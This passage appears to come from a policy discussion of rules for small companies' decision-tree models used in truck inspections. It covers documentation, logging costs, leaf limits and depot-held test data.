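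The objection is much weaker for a small company that fits its own decision tree, because the model takes up one page and that page is most of the documentation. Logging also costs little, since a million inspections at 500 bytes each take up about half a gigabyte, which fits on any office computer. A limit on leaves might help such a company compete, because it removes the advantage of firms that can afford to train very large networks.

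Testing would still cost more than a small supplier could easily pay, since somebody has to take the trucks apart. The depot should pay for it instead. It would then own the test data, and could hide them from all bidders and reuse them when the contractor delivers the next version.
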